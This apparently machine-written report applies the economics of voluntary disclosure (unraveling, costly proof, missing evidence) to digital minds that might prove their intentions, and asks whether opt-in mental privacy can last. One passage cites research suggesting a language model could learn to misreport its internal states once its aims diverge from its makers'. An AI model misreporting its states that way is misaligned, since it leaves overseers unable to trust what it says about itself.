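# Voluntary proofs about one's own mind, and whether silence can survive them

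## Proofs about one's own mind and the promise that they are optional

Voluntary disclosure means revealing a private fact, with evidence, when no rule demands it. For example, a borrower might show a lender her tax records, or a job applicant might pay for his own drug test and attach the result. Around 1980, economists studying sellers and companies noticed that when people can prove good news, others begin to take silence as bad news, so a disclosure that nobody ordered becomes hard to refuse. The same reasoning applies, at least in theory, to a mind that could prove what it intends. There it conflicts with what this report calls opt-in mental privacy, the promise, as advocates usually put it, that nobody learns what is in a mind without that mind's consent.

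### Minds that others could inspect

In the plainest sense, a digital mind is a mind that runs as software. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, count only computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. They surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, whose median estimates were a 90 percent chance that such systems are possible in principle and a 50 percent chance that somebody will have created one by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the idea seriously. The reading guide *Digital Minds* (May 2026 version) defines the term more broadly, as any artificial system, from advanced AIs to future emulations of human brains, that could matter morally for its own sake. It leaves open whether any present system matters in this way.

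The argument about disclosure requires less than either definition. It needs only a system whose internal states steer its later actions, as intentions do, and someone else with a stake in those states. Whether the system feels anything matters a great deal for whether its privacy deserves protection, but hardly affects how others interpret its silence. *Against Coercion* (2026) defends a functional view of this kind, which defines a mental state by its causal role. On that view, language models already have internal states that function like human concepts in producing their output, although researchers have not yet established how far the similarity goes.

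We can study a brain only slowly and from the outside. Scanners pick up rough traces of its activity, and nobody can pause it, copy it or rerun it from an earlier state. Whoever holds a software mind's file has its complete state, and can copy it, put the copy in an invented situation, watch what it does, then reset it and try another situation. Carl Shulman proposed much the same for emulations, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson reproduced in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Examiners would run exhaustive psychological tests on copies, stage situations for them and observe the running software directly, until they had a clear picture of the copies' loyalties. Hanson's own *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy of emulated humans, adds a cruder method, in which two emulations set matching brain areas to matching states and so read each other's surface thoughts.

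Someone can have a complete record of a mind, such as every number in a large neural network, and still not know which parts of it represent a plan. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect that people will eventually be able to inspect the motivations of AIs, and perhaps of humans too. But they also think that cryptography could make some things easier to hide in a digital world, and that humans would find it "nontrivial" to verify that an AI is trustworthy even when it is. How far today's methods can verify an intention is an open question.

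### Saying and proving

The easiest way for a mind to let others know it has good intentions is to say so, but this tells them very little. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, a law article about people who volunteer verified data on themselves, explains why with two borrowers, Alice, who will repay, and Bob, who will not. Alice can tell the lender that she is a good risk, but Bob can say the same thing just as easily, so the lender learns nothing from either of them. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Alice's employment history does help the lender, because Bob cannot produce one like it.

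Digital minds have the same problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a model with accurate access to its own states could explain its motives faithfully, but also the worry that it could learn to report selectively, or to misreport, once it notices that its aims diverge from those of its makers. Better self-knowledge lets a model say more about itself but doesn't guarantee that it will.

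A verifiable disclosure is a statement that its maker can leave vague or withhold but cannot make falsely. A mind's type is a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) that measures how reliable its intentions are. A mind of type 0.8 can prove that its type is exactly 0.8, that it is above 0.5, or that it is between 0.6 and 0.9, or it can prove nothing. It cannot prove that its type is above 0.9. Formally, a mind of type t can name any set of types that contains t. If statements are not verifiable, any mind can name any set, so the receiver can ignore them all.

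In Peppet's account, verified disclosure used to be rare because checking took so much work. A lender had to telephone references and go through employment or tax records. Digital records now let people pass on facts that a third party has already checked. Penalties can also make disclosure believable. A buyer can believe what a seller says about an unopened crate if the buyer will count the goods on delivery and the law punishes liars heavily. Penalties work badly for claims about intentions, because a mind that has never broken its word may only have lacked a good enough opportunity to do so.

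Evidence also tends to reveal more than the claim it supports. Tax records that show a steady income, for example, also show who paid it. Cryptographers can avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined as proofs that convey nothing beyond the correctness of the claim.

Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, gives an example that needs only boxes and keys, retold here with a map. Ann wants to convince Ben that she can colour the map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, without showing him how. She swaps her three colours around at random, writes each country's colour on a slip, and locks each slip in its own box. Ben picks a border at random, Ann gives him the keys to the boxes for the two countries that share it, and he checks that their colours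 differ. They then repeat the process with a fresh swap. If Ann has no valid colouring, at least one border must have matching colours, so on a map with 100 borders Ben has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching her each round. After 1,000 rounds, her chance of having escaped is below one in 20,000. If she does have a valid colouring, Ben only ever sees two different colours picked at random, which he could have written down himself without meeting her. In cryptography, this is what it means for him to learn nothing beyond the truth of her claim.

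In the real protocol, a cryptographic commitment replaces the boxes. Vadhan reports that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (a standard assumption), such proofs exist for every claim that has a short proof a computer can check. Applying them to a mind is difficult because somebody must first write "this mind intends to keep its promise" as a statement that a computer can test against the mind's code and state.

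Bostrom and Shulman describe a way to get a similar effect without cryptography. The inspector could be a digital mind with full access to the audited hardware. It would report only whether criminal activity is taking place, then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that all parties could check how it works.

### An applicant for a position of trust

Suppose a digital mind applies to manage other people's savings. Its type measures how trustworthy it is, from 0 for a mind that will run off with the money at the first chance to 1 for a mind that will keep its word whatever the temptation. The mind knows its own type. The receiver, in this case the fund considering the application, knows only that applicants' types are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The fund gives the applicant terms equal to the type it expects, so terms of 0.7 might mean control over 70 percent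 of the savings. Every applicant wants the best terms it can get, whatever its type.

The fund has a reason to follow this rule. Suppose its terms are a, the true type is t, and its loss is (a − t)², since too much trust invites theft and too little wastes a good manager. Its expected loss is then (a − E[t])² plus the variance of t, where E[t] is the mean of its belief. Its choice of a doesn't affect the variance, so it minimizes its expected loss by setting a equal to E[t].

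Without any means of proof, the applicants pool, meaning that different types behave alike and the fund treats each one as average. The average type is 0.5, so everyone gets 0.5. A mind of type 0.9 receives 0.4 less than it would if the fund knew its type, and a mind of type 0.1 receives 0.4 more. Peppet's lender is in the same position when it cannot tell Alice from Bob, so it either charges both the higher rate or turns both away.

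Once proof is possible, an applicant may still offer none. The fund's response depends on which minds it thinks keep quiet. If it believes that silence has nothing to do with type, perhaps because reserved minds come in all qualities, it stays at 0.5. If it believes that every mind above 0.8 would have come forward, it places the silent applicant's type between 0 and 0.8 and lowers its terms to 0.4. If it suspects the worst, it offers 0. Marking an applicant down in this way is called drawing a sceptical inference, which means reading silence as a sign that the hidden fact is unfavourable. The inference comes in degrees, and the fund can draw it without hostility and without inspecting any mind. Lower terms for silence then give more minds a reason to speak up, and the unraveling argument is about where that process stops.

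The example is deliberately simple. It assumes that a proof takes no money or effort, that every mind can give one, that the fund knows this, and that proving its type does a mind no harm. Much of the disagreement over mental privacy is about which of these assumptions would fail in a real case.

### What "optional" has to mean

Opt-in mental privacy combines three promises: nobody reads a mind without its consent, nobody is worse off for refusing, and a mind that agrees reveals only the fact at issue.

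Car insurance shows that a scheme can meet one of these conditions and not another. Peppet describes how the American insurer Progressive offered drivers up to 25 percent off their premiums if they let a monitor record their driving time, speed and habits. Nobody had to accept the monitor, so the scheme met the condition of consent. But the insurer only needed to know how likely a driver was to make a claim, and the monitor recorded much more than that. Some other insurers' devices logged location too. The consequences of refusing are harder to judge. Peppet asks how long it will be before unwillingness to fit the monitor amounts to an admission of bad driving, even if a discount for volunteers looks harmless.

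A digital mind's consent depends first on security, because a thief who steals a copy has everything in it. Most of the emulations in *The Age of Em* fear such theft, which could expose their secrets, among other harms. Governments may also decline to promise that proofs are optional. Bostrom and Shulman think that society will need to monitor what happens inside privately owned computers, partly because somebody could imprison or abuse a digital mind there unseen, and partly because some AIs could be dangerous. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey, however, named monitoring among the safety measures that might harm digital minds. Security also cannot prevent every violation of consent. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that violates somebody's privacy "merely by thinking", because it can work out their inner thoughts from public behaviour alone.

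The promise to reveal only the fact at issue is more technically feasible, because zero-knowledge proofs and forgetful inspectors are designed to do this. A proof that t exceeds 0.5 could reveal nothing about the mind's memories, tastes or grudges. It would not protect a mind that refuses, because the fund also notices when no proof arrives.

Whether "refusing costs nothing" is true depends on what refusing is compared with. Compared with a world in which nobody can prove anything, it is true only if a silent applicant still gets 0.5. Compared with what the fund would offer if it knew the truth, a mind of type 0.2 that stays silent and gets 0.4 is 0.2 better off. The first comparison fits the promise better, because the promise is made to minds of every type, including those with something to hide.

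Lawyers have mostly worked on consent. Peppet notes that control over one's own information has been the dominant American definition of privacy, but he argues that this control can work against the people who have it, because others can press them to disclose the information. He quotes Jeff Carter, an executive at a company that was putting iris scanners across the Mexican city of León, on people who stay out once most others have joined: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you."

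The question is whether the ability to prove good intentions puts those who refuse at a disadvantage, even when nobody reads a mind by force and every proof reveals as little as cryptography allows. There are six competing answers. The bleakest is that silence cannot last, because once proof is easy, the better minds will keep disclosing until only the worst stay silent. Many economists reply that silence stays ambiguous when proof takes money or effort, or when a mind may have no proof to give. Another view is that full openness can give others the means to exploit whoever discloses, so good minds have their own reasons to keep quiet. Some writers hope for norms of discretion, under which people don't ask and don't hold silence against anyone. Others think the law must forbid receivers to use the information, since a right to withhold it does not by itself remove the pressure to disclose.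 The last proposal is to design certificates that report only pass or fail, which might keep disclosure well short of revealing a mind's exact type.

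## The view that silence cannot last

The standard illustration of why silence might not last is a crate of oranges, an example the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart used in a 1980 paper on takeover bids. In Peppet's version, a buyer wants a sealed crate that holds up to 100 oranges. If anyone opened it before the sale, the fruit would rot on the journey. The seller has no duty to say how many oranges are inside, but can't safely lie, because the buyer will count them on delivery.

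A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because otherwise the buyer will assume there are fewer and offer less. The buyer knows this, so he concludes that a silent seller has at most 99. The seller with 99 then has the same reason to speak, and so on down to the seller with one orange. The buyer can reach these conclusions by considering who would gain from speaking, without suspecting anyone of lying.

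Economists call this process unraveling. The best members of a silent pool disclose to avoid being treated as average, then the best of those who remain do the same, until the pool collapses. Peppet credits the word to the economist Kip Viscusi, who in 1978 described how sellers of above-average quality distinguish themselves one after another, so that the group "unravels from the top down".

### Five types of applicant

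The buyer of oranges is pessimistic from the start. Unraveling also happens when the receiver begins by treating silent parties as average. Take the savings fund again, and suppose that applicants come in five equally common types, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The fund still gives each applicant terms equal to the type it expects. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, built a laboratory game on the same five types and found that real players were less sceptical than the theory assumes. In theory, the pool shrinks like this:

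| Types still silent | What silence is worth | Types that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

At first, silence earns 3, the average of all five types. Types 4 and 5 can do better by proving what they are, while type 3 gets 3 either way and has no reason to disclose. Once the fund realizes that types 4 and 5 have disclosed, it values silence at 2, and type 3 has to disclose to keep getting 3. The value of silence then falls to 1.5, so type 2 discloses too. Type 1 can disclose or not, because the fund now knows what it is in either case.

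Type 2 is worse off once proof is possible, receiving 2 instead of 3. Nobody forces it to disclose, and it does so because staying silent would give it only 1.5. But it would have preferred that nobody could prove anything. It can no longer get 3 by staying silent because the better types, acting only in their own interest, disclosed.

When types are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the original example, every round leaves some silent members who are better than the silent group's average. Jiang's lecture slides from Duke University, *Communication games between managers and market*, work through this case for a manager who is selling a firm. Silence is worth 1/2 at first, so everyone above 1/2 discloses. It is then worth 1/4, then 1/8, and after ten rounds less than 0.0005. The rounds are steps in the reasoning and no time has to pass between them, so a fund that understands the argument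 can offer a silent applicant 0 on the first day.

Unraveling leaves the average terms at 0.5, and applicants above the middle gain in total what those below it lose. The fund benefits because, under the loss rule (a − t)², its expected loss falls from the variance of the types, 1/12 or about 0.083, when the applicants pool to zero when it knows every type. So the fund and the applicants above the middle have reasons to welcome proofs, which is part of why the argument worries people who care about privacy.

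### Why no silent pool survives

The argument doesn't depend on there being five types, or on how common each one is. Suppose some set of types stays silent and the fund gives each of them the set's average, m. If the set contains two or more different types, its best member is better than m, because an average of different numbers is always below the largest. That member could prove its type and receive more than m, so it would not stay silent with the others.

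This leaves at most one silent type, which must be the lowest. If only type 3 were silent, silence would be worth 3, and types 1 and 2 would stop disclosing to get that higher value. The same would happen with any silent type above the lowest.

For a continuous range of types, Jiang makes the same point with a disclosure threshold, t\*. Minds above t\* disclose their type, and minds below it stay silent. A mind exactly at t\* must be indifferent between proving its type, which earns t\*, and staying silent, which earns the average of all types below t\*. If proof earned it more, minds just below t\* would disclose too, and t\* would not be the threshold. When types are evenly spread, the average below t\* is t\*/2, so t\* must equal t\*/2, which is true only when t\* = 0. Other distributions give the same result, because the average of the types below a point is less than that point unless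 the point is the bottom of the scale.

Jin and colleagues note that the game has other outcomes in which nobody has a reason to change what they do. The fund could announce that it will give terms of 0 to any applicant who hands over a proof. Everyone would then stay silent and receive 0.5. But the fund would not want to carry out its threat. If a mind did prove that its type was 0.9, the fund would lose 0.81 under its loss rule by giving it 0, and nothing by giving it 0.9. Game theorists usually discard outcomes that rest on such threats, and once they do, only full disclosure remains.

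### Vague statements and incomplete evidence

So far a mind could either prove its exact type or prove nothing. One that values its privacy might want something in between, such as a proof that its type is above 0.5. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that a rational audience takes such a statement to mean the lowest value consistent with it. His example is a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller says it contains at least six, a rational buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more.

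Grossman's proof works for any true statement, including one that only narrows the quality to a few separate values. Suppose sellers of several different qualities all make the same statement. Buyers will pay a price that reflects the mixture, which is less than the best seller's quality is worth. The best seller would therefore state its exact quality instead and receive its full worth, so sellers of different worth never make the same statement. A mind that proves only that its type is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.7 gets the terms for 0.3, and a mind of type 0.8 that proves only that it is above 0.5 gets barely better terms than a type of 0.5. The argument depends on the exact statement being available, so a certificate that comes only as pass or fail needs separate treatment.

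Grossman also found that full disclosure doesn't depend on competition. He thought it fairly obvious that good sellers will set themselves apart from bad ones when many compete, so he considered a monopolist who would never deal with the same buyers again and therefore had the strongest reason to mislead them. Even this seller ended up disclosing everything. The pressure to disclose comes from the better and worse versions of the seller that the buyer has to imagine because he can't tell which one he is facing. A single digital mind with no rivals would face the same pressure.

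He then turned to qualities that are too costly to describe or check, such as how well someone built a car. A buyer can still see whether the car breaks down. If worse cars break down more often and buyers dislike risk, the best arrangement for both sides together is a full warranty at the highest price the buyer will accept. Since that arrangement already maximizes their combined gain, a seller could do better by offering less cover only at the buyer's expense, and the buyer would refuse. A digital mind might similarly post a bond that it forfeits if it breaks its promise. Reluctance to post the bond would then be informative even if nobody could read the mind's intentions directly. The comparison is loose, though, because a mind that means to run off with the savings may be willing to lose a smaller bond.

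Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently reached the full-disclosure result in a model where the informed party can have evidence about quality without a certificate of quality itself. A salesman has a fixed number of pieces of data about a product, and he can report or conceal each one but can't misreport any. This is closer to the likely situation of a digital mind, which may have many test results but no single document that gives its type.

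Milgrom compared likelihoods to determine which evidence counts as good news. Suppose reliable minds resist a staged temptation nine times in ten, and unreliable ones three times in ten. A record of resisting is then three times as likely to come from a reliable mind as from an unreliable one (0.9/0.3), while a record of giving in is only a seventh as likely (0.1/0.7). The first record is better news than the second for any receiver that isn't already certain, whatever it believed beforehand. Milgrom proved that comparing these ratios is exactly the right test. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any gap in the evidence, the buyer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds a fact only when it is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to show everything.

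Paul Milgrom and John Roberts returned to the problem in 1986, and Peppet quotes their summary of when it is safe to rely on an interested party. The decision-maker must know which decision that party wants and what information to ask for. The decision-maker's only equilibrium strategy is then to assume the worst about anything missing, which leads to the same decision as full information would. In their example, a used-car salesman knows about recent repairs, but a buyer who has no idea that such information exists can't hold its absence against him.

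### What the proof assumes

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts its conclusion has to deny one of its assumptions. There are five main ones:

- Proof costs nothing, and nobody can fake it. If proof is costly, the best silent mind may prefer the average to the expense. If weak minds can forge proofs, the fund has no reason to reward them.
- Everyone knows that the discloser has the proof. Otherwise a silent mind might just have nothing to show.
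- Receivers are sceptical. If the fund went on giving 0.5 to silent applicants after the better ones had left, every mind below 0.5 would stay quiet and unraveling would stop after one step.
- Every type wants the receiver to think it higher. A mind that expected to suffer for looking trustworthy, perhaps because others would take advantage of it, would not hurry to prove it.
- Nobody punishes disclosure, whether by refusing to deal with those who disclose or by shunning them.

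Jiang's slides name only two of these, that the manager always has the information (and the market knows the manager has it) and that disclosure is free. The rest are plausible when a manager is selling a firm, which may be why the slides leave them out. They are less obviously true when one party is asking another to reveal what is in its mind.

Peppet adds that scepticism about silence works only when there is a worst possible value to assume. Consumers can assume that a food with no vitamin content on its label contains none, because zero is the lowest possible amount. They can't do the same for fat, because an unlabelled product could contain slightly more than the worst labelled one or far more. The fund's scale ends at 0, so it avoids this problem. A scale of how much harm a mind might do would have no obvious end, so some fairly dangerous minds could stay silent and be mistaken for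 slightly dangerous ones.

### From oranges to people

Economists who study markets have mostly welcomed unraveling. Grossman asked whether the law needs to force sellers to disclose facts about their products as well as forbid them to lie. If silence collapses by itself, a rule against lying may be enough. The same reasoning is bad news for anyone who wants to keep a secret, as the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner pointed out. Peppet traces the idea to Posner's *The Economics of Justice* (1981) and finds its clearest statement in a 1998 dictionary entry. Posner argued that people who are above average in anything that others value will want to prove it, so discrediting facts about everyone else will tend to come out even if the law protects them. He concluded that people would "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) surrender their privacy, and that protecting it by law would be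 futile.

Posner allowed that unraveling would fail if the signal were easy to fake, or if disclosure were burdensome for some reason other than the wish to conceal. Neither exception has much to do with valuing privacy, so neither protects a person who simply likes to keep things to himself.

The economist Robert Frank named this idea the full disclosure principle in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Once some people gain by revealing a favourable trait, he wrote, "others will be forced to disclose their less favorable values". He applied it to hiring. A woman who has no plans for children, and knows that employers prefer this, has reason to mention it. Employers then assume that a candidate who says nothing is in the category they like least. Frank's example shows that a ban on asking won't work by itself, because candidates can volunteer the information.

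Peppet argued that this was no longer a curiosity. For a century and a half, he writes, companies mostly sorted people, which means they collected whatever records they could find and guessed. Cheap verified records let people signal instead, by handing over the facts themselves. He imagines a "personal prospectus" that holds a person's salary, medical history, tax records, court records and exam results, each linked to the institution that issued it. Instead of just telling a lender that she earns $100,000, an applicant would give the lender access to her employer's computer to confirm it.

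The prospectus works only because its owner controls it, which is why Peppet thinks that control alone protects her so little. A company can reward her for unlocking it and treat a refusal as information. "You can be sorted because you do not signal", he writes, and the company can do this without looking at any of her records. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2012, applied this point to laws built on consent, which generally find no invasion of privacy when a person agrees to share data. If everyone has to agree in order to compete, the result is much the same as if employers and officials could demand the information directly.

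A car insurance example shows how a reward for volunteers turns into a charge for everyone else. Suppose that half of an insurer's drivers are careful and cost it $800 a year each, the other half cost it $1,200 each, and it breaks even by charging everyone $1,000. It then offers a premium of $800 to anyone whose monitor shows careful driving. When the careful drivers accept, the insurer has to charge the remaining drivers the $1,200 that each of them costs. Although it never penalized anyone for refusing a monitor, the occasional careful driver who dislikes being watched now pays $400 a year more than other careful drivers.

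When Peppet wrote, there was little evidence that real insurance markets had reached this stage. Progressive's monitoring scheme was available in forty states but had only about 10,000 customers. This shows that some careful drivers volunteered, which is the first row of the table above, but not that insurers marked down those who declined, which Peppet presents as a danger to come. His case from León is weaker still. Global Rainmakers, the company behind the city's iris scanners, planned to force convicted criminals to enrol and expected everyone else to join for the convenience of using banks and buses. An iris scan proves who somebody is but reveals little about how good they are, and the warning about opting out came from the company selling the scanners. The case shows how a seller might use the pressure, but it is poor evidence that the pressure had worked.

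Peppet does not go as far as Posner. He expects unraveling to be slow and uneven, and only partial in some markets. But he thinks most of its assumptions will hold where it matters. Insurers and banks are sophisticated enough to draw the inference, and they know that their customers have the information. An insurer knows that you know how much junk food you eat, and you know that it knows.

Some of these assumptions look even safer for a digital mind. The fund deciding whether to entrust savings to it would be at least as sophisticated as a car insurer, and would know that the mind's file is a complete record of the mind. Unlike a driver whose driving has never been monitored, the mind couldn't plausibly say that there is nothing to inspect. It could still say that nobody knows how to find its intentions in the file, so the unraveling argument would fully apply only once somebody had built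 a test that the fund trusted.

### When a proof leaks nothing

A mind can have good reasons to refuse an inspection. Its memories might include a client's medical history or an employer's trade secrets, which an inspector checking its honesty would also see. Better technology could remove this reason. The essay *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, published on the forum LessWrong, centres on this possibility. It argues that if a mechanism demonstrably reveals nothing that a machine has a legitimate reason to withhold, then a machine that refuses the mechanism has confessed.

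The essay uses "machine" to cover AI systems, companies, armies and governments, because all are powerful systems that can act against people's rights. It argues that people should be able to check on machines, which it says have no privacy rights. It does not argue for machines monitoring people, and it rejects the claim that those with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. For example, a cloud provider might claim that it doesn't train AI on its customers' data. A purpose-built inspection system could examine the training data and the resulting models, and report only whether the claim is true. The provider could then no longer cite its intellectual property as a reason to refuse inspection.

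Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 companies misuse their customers' data and that all ten refuse inspection. Because inspection would expose trade secrets, 36 of the 90 honest companies refuse as well. Only 10 of the 46 refusers, about 22 percent, are guilty, so a customer who treated refusal as a confession would be wrong more than three times out of four. Now suppose that a zero-knowledge proof protects the trade secrets, and only one honest company still refuses. Ten of the eleven refusers, about 91 percent, are now guilty. The guilty companies behave the same way in both cases, but refusal becomes strong evidence of guilt because almost all the honest companies stop refusing.

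The same change speeds up unraveling. Each honest company that comes forward makes silence look worse for the honest ones that remain, so more of them give in. Designers of privacy-preserving proofs usually mean to protect the party giving the proof, and the proofs do keep the contents of its records private, but they also remove the innocent explanations for refusing. Peppet describes a small case of this. The American car insurer AnPac gives a discount if a teenager's parents fit a device that tells them where the car is, whether it is speeding and whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. The insurer never receives the data. It gives the discount because it takes the family's willingness to fit the device as a sign that they care about safety, so a family that declines gets no discount even though it has kept nothing from the insurer.

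How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends heavily on how many innocent companies also refuse. If nine honest companies still refused in the example above, only 10 of the 19 refusers would be guilty. Honest companies might refuse because the proof is expensive, or because they don't trust the people who wrote the software. The most striking of the essay's historical cases is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Other exchanges, such as Kraken, adopted a method that lets each customer check that the exchange has counted their balance, without showing them anyone else's, and lets the exchange prove that it holds enough to cover the total. According to the essay, FTX ignored the method, and when it collapsed in 2022 it turned out to have spent billions in customer deposits. But this case was chosen because the refuser turned out to be guilty. To know how much a refusal was worth as evidence,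 one would also have to count the solvent exchanges that hadn't adopted the method, which the essay doesn't do.

The essay is more open about the engineering problems. A machine could supply only the data that makes it look good, so the verifier has to know where all the relevant hardware and records are. The verifier also has to be checked, and the essay proposes several independent mechanisms, with code that both sides can audit. A commenter doubted that the method could work for the cloud provider, or for a government asked to prove that it spies only on people named in warrants, because the proof would have to cover too much data. Proving crypto balances, the commenter wrote, is "very, very much easy mode". If the commenter is right, the confession argument currently applies to little besides bank balances. Where no leak-free mechanism exists, the essay falls back on a weaker sign of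 bad faith, a powerful party's lack of interest in helping to build one.

The essay's denial of privacy rights to machines matters more for digital minds than for companies. Most people will agree that a cloud provider has no inner life to shield, but somebody might create a digital mind that has one, and the essay doesn't say how its claim would apply to it. The statistical part of the argument doesn't need the claim, because refusals are informative whenever guilty parties refuse more often than innocent ones, whether or not anyone has a right to refuse. Rights could still matter indirectly. If a large share of minds, good and bad alike, refused every inspection on principle, there would always be many innocent refusers, and silence would remain ambiguous. But refusing on principle brings worse terms as other minds accept inspection. Once the savings fund's pool has unraveled, a mind of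 type 0.9 that refuses on principle receives terms of 0, the same as a mind the fund knew would steal the money at the first chance.

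## The view that silence stays ambiguous when proof is costly or may be missing

The fund can offer 0 for silence only if it has ruled out every innocent reason for staying silent. Economists soon pointed out that a mind may find proof too expensive or have none to give. Either reason can keep a group of minds silent permanently, and the savings fund example shows how many stay silent and on what terms.

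### A price on proof

Suppose a proof costs the applicant c, in the same units as the fund's terms, so that a mind of type 0.7 keeps 0.7 − c after proving its type. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia (1983) each added a cost like this to the unraveling argument. Smith gives the general solution in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

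If every mind below a threshold t stays silent, silence earns t/2, the average type below t. The mind exactly at t must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

When proof was free, the same condition was t = t/2, which only t = 0 satisfies. With a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, so the lowest fifth of minds stay silent and receive 0.1 each. A mind of type 0.15 could prove its type, but it would receive only 0.05 after the cost.

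The pool of silent minds still shrinks in rounds, but it never empties. While silence is worth 0.5, only minds above 0.6 gain by giving a proof that costs 0.1. Once they leave, silence is worth 0.3, and minds above 0.4 gain by leaving. The cutoff then moves to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, halving its distance from 0.2 each time.

A cost of 0.5 stops disclosure altogether. Disclosing would leave even a mind of type 1 with 0.5, the same as it would get by staying silent with everyone else. In Smith's general version, disclosure stops once the cost reaches the gap between the best type and the average type.

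So some minds still stay silent, but the promise that nobody is worse off for refusing mostly fails. A silent mind gets t/2, and t is 2c, so it gets c. When a proof costs 0.1, a silent mind gets 0.1, compared with the 0.5 it would get if nobody could prove anything. The promise holds in full only when a proof costs 0.5 or more, and then no mind gains from proving anything.

Many of the minds that disclose are worse off too. At a cost of 0.1, types between 0.2 and 0.6 pay for a proof and end up with less than 0.5. The fund's terms still average 0.5, so applicants as a group lose what they spend on proofs, an average of 0.08 each. Smith notes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is good for society and that governments should subsidize sales made without it, though he warned that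 his results seemed to depend on nobody being able to lie. In the savings example, the fund also gains from knowing more, so the spending isn't all waste.

Lowering the cost of proof can raise total spending on it, because more applicants then buy it. If a proof costs c, the average applicant spends c(1 − 2c), which is 0.08 when c is 0.4, rises to 0.125 when c is 0.25, and falls back to 0.08 only when c is 0.1.

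When types aren't spread evenly from 0 to 1, more than one threshold can satisfy the condition. Smith shows that every type does at least as well under the higher threshold, where more minds stay silent. Minds that are silent under both thresholds get better terms under the higher one, because better minds are silent alongside them. Minds that switch to silence could still disclose, so they must do at least as well by staying silent. The best minds disclose either way and get the same terms. A population of minds could therefore settle into more disclosure than benefits any of them, because the fund expects it.

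### What a proof might cost a mind

The most obvious burden is computation, since producing a zero-knowledge proof about a long calculation generally takes far more work than the calculation itself, and a claim about a whole mind could involve a very long calculation. Inspection can also interrupt a mind's work, although testing a copy may barely disturb the original. A group that punished its members for disclosing would add a similar burden.

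Proofs can also reveal side information. Accountants call the resulting losses proprietary costs, and Smith thinks costs are the more likely explanation for corporate silence when managers clearly have the facts. For example, firms often redact details from contracts they must file with the American securities regulator, and managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, places or dates when investors ask. Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal less side information about a digital mind, but might take more computation.

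A mind may also not know how the fund will react to its proof. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing*, Suijs (2001) modelled two firms that compete for one investor's money. Each firm knows its own return but not whether that return is high or low for its industry, which the investor does know. By disclosing, a firm might reveal that it is the worse investment. If each firm thinks it unlikely that it has the high return, both may prefer to stay silent. In another possible equilibrium, firms disclose low returns and withhold high ones, because an investor who finds the industry unpromising will put the money elsewhere unless the firms reassure him. Full disclosure is also possible if the investor can commit to thinking the worst of silence. A digital mind that proved its type to be 0.7, without knowing whether the fund's other applicants were at 0.5 or 0.9, would take a similar gamble.

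Smith notes that the model is often criticized for assuming that a proof costs every type the same. If a certifier instead took a fifth of whatever terms the mind receives, a mind at the threshold t would keep 0.8t by disclosing and get t/2 by staying silent. These are equal only when t is 0, so the pool of silent minds would unravel completely. A proportional fee can sustain silence only if it takes at least half of the terms. The cost of computation is probably closer to a fixed charge, which would let the weakest minds stay silent because they gain least from a proof.

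Sellers of used cars seem to disclose less when disclosure costs more. Peppet cites a 2011 study of the auction site eBay Motors by the economist Gregory Lewis. Photographs of a car's exterior are cheap to post, and buyers can check them when they collect the car, so sellers post them and buyers suspect a listing without any.

### When the mind may have no proof

Cost can't explain every silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He answered that investors don't know whether the manager has any news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further, and Jiang says that a silent manager in it gets the benefit of the doubt.

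Suppose a proof is free, but only a share p of minds can give one, perhaps because the available test works on only some kinds of software. The fund can't tell which minds the test works on, and the ability to give a proof is independent of a mind's type.

Minds that can prove their type do so if it is above t. The silent group then has two parts. A share 1 − p of all applicants have no proof, and their average type is 1/2. A further share p × t have a proof but keep it back, and their average type is t/2. The fund's terms for silence are the average over both parts:

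((1 − p)/2 + pt²/2) / ((1 − p) + pt).

A mind at the threshold receives t if it discloses, so t must equal this average. Multiplying both sides by twice the denominator gives 2(1 − p)t + 2pt² = (1 − p) + pt², or

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0.

The positive solution of this quadratic equation is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

| Share of minds that can give a proof | Threshold, and terms for silence | Applicants who stay silent | Silent applicants who are keeping back a proof |
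|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The pool of silent minds survives because minds without a proof have to stay in it. These include any of type 0.9 that lack a proof, and they keep the average up, so minds with poor results can hide among them. Suppose one mind in ten has no proof. A mind of type 0.1 that could prove its type gets 0.24 by keeping quiet, and the fund can't punish it without also punishing the minds that have no proof.

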